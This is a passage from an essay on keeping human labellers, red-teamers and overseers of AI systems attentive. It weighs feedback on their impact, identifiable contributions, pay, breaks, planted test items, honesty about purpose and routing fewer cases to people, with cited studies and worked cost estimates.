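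Well-known studies can overstate an effect. DellaVigna and Pope averaged the results of five papers on task significance and found an effect of 0.19 standard deviations. When they gave more weight to the more-cited papers, the average rose to 0.80.

*Meaning at Work* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2025), the longest and largest of these field experiments, tested a different approach and followed 2,976 office workers at a multinational company for two years. The company invited a random selection of them to a workshop about what gives their lives meaning and whether their jobs fit it, rather than telling them that their work mattered.

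The invitation raised the share of people who left each year by 2.8 percentage points, from 13.2%, and lowered the share who performed below standard by 2.6 points, from 10.4%. About half of that improvement in performance came from weak performers leaving and half from people getting better at their jobs. So helping people think about meaning can raise average performance partly by helping some of them decide to leave.

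The workshop was cheap because employees ran it. Ashraf and colleagues estimate an annual return of 3.8% if the improvement lasts one year and at least 72% if it lasts two. With outside consultants, the return would be only 2% even if the improvement lasted two years. An employer would therefore gain little from running such a workshop for labellers whose project may end next week.

Surveys of ordinary workers show a weaker link. Cnossen and Nikolova (2024), in *Work Meaningfulness and Effort*, analysed answers from 2,142 Dutch workers. People who found their work one standard deviation more meaningful reported 0.09 standard deviations more effort and agreed 0.21 standard deviations more strongly that employees should always do their best. These answers come from a single survey, so people could instead be finding more meaning in work because they have put more into it. People may also exaggerate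 how hard they work.

Workers who said they got the appreciation and support they deserved found their work more meaningful. Each standard deviation increase in appreciation and support was associated with a 0.24 standard deviation increase in meaning, compared with about 0.05 for freedom at work and about 0.06 for having the right skills. This is a further sign that recognition and purpose are hard to separate in practice.

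### Showing people what their judgements changed

If someone suspects that nobody uses her work, the most direct remedy is to show her how it was used. For a red-teamer or an overseer, a message can be enough. The developer could tell a red-teamer that the attack she reported no longer works, or an overseer that the command she refused would have deleted a customer's files.

A labeller's effect is harder to show, because a reward model learns from everyone's comparisons at once. To measure it, the developer would have to retrain the model without her comparisons. The developer can more easily report the effect of a whole batch, such as a fall from 6% to 2% in answers that give a wrong medical dose. This shows that the batch was used, but not that her part of it was needed.

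Nobody appears to have tested such messages on AI feedback workers. The closest evidence is a year-long study at IBM. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of annotators who wrote test conversations with a chatbot and corrected its answers. One group worked for IBM and dealt directly with the researchers. The other worked for an outside firm and communicated with the researchers only through a representative of that firm.

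The annotators with direct contact spent longer on the task and wrote better conversations, though fewer and less varied ones. But IBM's own annotators earned an hourly wage, while the others had a financial incentive for each task, which is a reason to hurry. Direct contact also made it easier to ask questions. The study therefore supports combining closer contact with hourly pay, but it can't show that annotators cared more because they knew who would use their work.

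Showing raters the results can also distort their judgements. A rater who sees which answers the developer liked may start choosing those, as the audio annotators in China learned to hear what their reviewers heard. The developer can reduce this risk by sharing results only after the project ends. But if a worker fears that she is training her replacement, proof that her ratings improved the model would only confirm that fear.

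### Making each contribution identifiable

People may also put in less effort when nobody can tell their work from anyone else's. Labelling software usually records who gave each answer, so the main cost is paying someone to review the answers. If a reviewer who earns $30 an hour spends 15 minutes a week on each worker, reading and responding to a few of their judgements, the cost is $7.50 per worker per week.

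The evidence for this remedy is indirect. The letter-sheet and assembly-line experiments both suggest that people do more when someone sees their work or depends on it, but neither isolated the effect of making contributions identifiable.

Putting a rater's name on a label also doesn't make the label more necessary. In the earlier example of five raters who are each right 80% of the time, one rater's vote decides the result in only 15% of cases, whether or not anyone knows it is hers. If the employer asked only one rater about each item, her vote would always decide, but her accuracy would have to rise from 80% to 94% to match that of a majority of five.

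Identifying raters has another drawback in matters of taste. A rater who knows that a reviewer will read her answers may hide an unusual but sincere preference.

### Clearer instructions and better pay

Clear instructions help people who are willing to try but don't know what a good answer is. The employer needs a few days to write them and a trial with a small group, which is a small expense compared with paying hundreds of people to guess. Clear instructions can also fix errors that motivation can't, such as the misunderstood definitions in Beck and colleagues' study of emissions figures. But they don't give someone a reason to try if she thinks nobody reads her answers.

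Better pay helps recruit workers and reduces resentment, and workers may deserve it whether or not it increases their effort. But it has a poor record of making work more careful. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, describes an experiment with crowdworkers who analysed information about disasters. Higher pay did not always bring more or better work, and it even made labels less accurate. The researchers had trouble recruiting enough participants, so this evidence is weaker than DellaVigna and Pope's.

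How the employer pays may matter more than how much. Pay per item rewards haste. Hourly pay doesn't, but it also pays people for working slowly. A bonus for quality avoids both problems if the employer can measure quality. In the food bank experiment, though, a bonus did not make up for the effort lost when the judge was an AI.

### Breaks and rotation

Breaks and rotation help with fading attention but not with doubts about purpose. Direct evidence for breaks comes from Mackworth's old monitoring experiments, in which a half-hour break restored performance. Participants in those experiments watched and listened for signals, though, which takes less thought than reading the record of an agent's run.

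The cost of rest breaks depends on whether someone must review every action. Suppose an overseer catches 80% of harmful actions in the first half hour after a rest and 60% from then on, and that ten minutes of rest restores her attention. In a four-hour shift without breaks, she catches 62.5% of the harmful actions she sees. If she rests for ten minutes after every half hour, she catches 80% but reviews only three quarters as many actions. To have every action reviewed, the employer would need a third more hours of work, and the share of harmful actions missed would fall from 37.5% to 20%.

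Rotation could take less time away from useful work if overseers switch to another task, such as writing rubrics, instead of resting. It is uncertain whether this restores attention as well as a break does. Overseers also need time to get back into a long record after leaving it, so employers should let them finish one before they switch.

### Planted test items

Planted test items give people a reason to be careful even if they doubt the purpose of their work. In the model of effort, they raise $\pi$, the chance that someone notices and rewards care. They also let an employer measure whether the other remedies work.

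The incentive can be weaker than it looks. Suppose reading an answer properly takes an extra 30 seconds, which is worth 15 cents to a rater who earns $18 an hour. If 5% of items are tests and a careless rater gets 30% more of them wrong than a careful one (counting in percentage points), carelessness costs her an extra failed test on

$$0.05 \times 0.3 = 1.5\%$$

of items. For money alone to make care worthwhile, each failed test must cost her at least $0.15/0.015 = \$10$, more than half an hour's pay. The risk of suspension can easily be worth that much. But an employer who relies on it will also frighten careful people, who sometimes fail a test by mistake.

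A few test items can't reliably separate careful raters from careless ones. Suppose careful raters get 95% of test items right and careless ones get 80%. If the pass mark is 18 out of 20, about 8% of careful raters fail and 21% of careless ones pass. With 100 test items and a pass mark of 90, both error rates fall to about 1%. A rater who judges 100 items a day, 5 of them tests, would take four working days to see 20 tests and 20 working days to see 100.

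Test items could also help overseers, who tend to miss harmful actions partly because they see so few. If 10 in 1,000 real actions are harmful, adding 40 harmless imitations of them raises the share that an overseer should refuse from 1% to nearly 5%. At 8 seconds per decision, the imitations add about five minutes to her work. She may catch more of the harmful actions, but she may also refuse more safe ones, so the employer should count both.

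Tests can't show whether a rater has thought hard about a matter of taste, because such questions have no known answer. A rater who passes every test may also still believe that the rest of her labels are discarded.

### Telling the truth about purpose

An employer could try to increase effort by inventing a purpose for the work. This would be wrong even if it worked. If people accept low pay because they are told the work helps cancer research, and it doesn't, the employer has cheated them of part of what they agreed to work for.

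It could also fail, because workers share information in chat groups and projects that disappear overnight give them reason to be suspicious. Chadi and colleagues found that even honest news that their work had lost its purpose reduced archive workers' later effort, unless they were also given a true substitute purpose.

Employers are more tempted to exaggerate the purpose of work than to invent one. The Red Cross groups worked about equally hard for one cent and for ten, so an employer might get as much effort by describing a trivial benefit as by providing a large one. How hard people work is therefore weak evidence that the purpose deserves their effort. A claim such as "your ratings make AI safe" may be partly true of the project but still mislead a worker about what her own ratings contribute.

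Exaggerating a task's importance can also waste effort. If an employer persuades an overseer that a check is vital when it takes more time than it saves, she will do it conscientiously and lose that time.

Sometimes a judgement that seems dispensable has a use that nobody has explained to the person making it. An employer can honestly tell one of five raters that her vote settles close cases, and that nobody knows in advance which cases will be close. Planted test items are also useful because they show how far the employer can trust the other labels. But if nobody acts on a reviewer's approvals and they have no other use, no honest explanation will make them matter. In that case, the employer can either give her the power to change the outcome or stop asking for her approval.

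### Fewer people, for judgements that count

Developers could leave routine judgements to models and ask people only about cases where their answers are likely to change something. This makes the work itself less dispensable, rather than changing how people feel about it. It also leaves more time for each case. At $18 an hour, $10,000 pays for 100,000 comparisons of 20 seconds each, or 5,000 of nearly seven minutes each.

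People may try harder when each of them supplies a larger share of an AI's training data. In an experiment by Klockmann and colleagues, participants were less selfish when their choices had more influence on an algorithm. But the experiment measured generosity, and nobody appears to have tested whether supplying a larger share makes labellers read more carefully.

The hardest part is deciding which judgements matter. If a model passes on only the cases it is unsure about, people will never see the ones where it is confident and wrong. Suppose a model judges 100,000 comparisons and gets 5,000 wrong. If it passes 5,000 cases to people and those include 3,000 of the errors, the other 2,000 errors are among the 95,000 cases that nobody reviews.

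The developer can look for hidden errors by also giving people a random sample of those cases. Only about 21 in a sample of 1,000 would be wrong, so the people checking it would again be looking for rare mistakes, a task in which attention fades and effort seems pointless. The developer could at least tell them truthfully that their sample is the only check on the other 94,000 cases.

Relying on fewer people also makes each person's carelessness more harmful, especially if the developer uses their answers to correct the model's. People who judge difficult cases all day may tire sooner, and beginners would have fewer easy cases to learn from. A small group may have a narrower range of tastes and ideas. The IBM annotators who worked closely with the researchers wrote better conversations, but the outside group wrote more varied ones.
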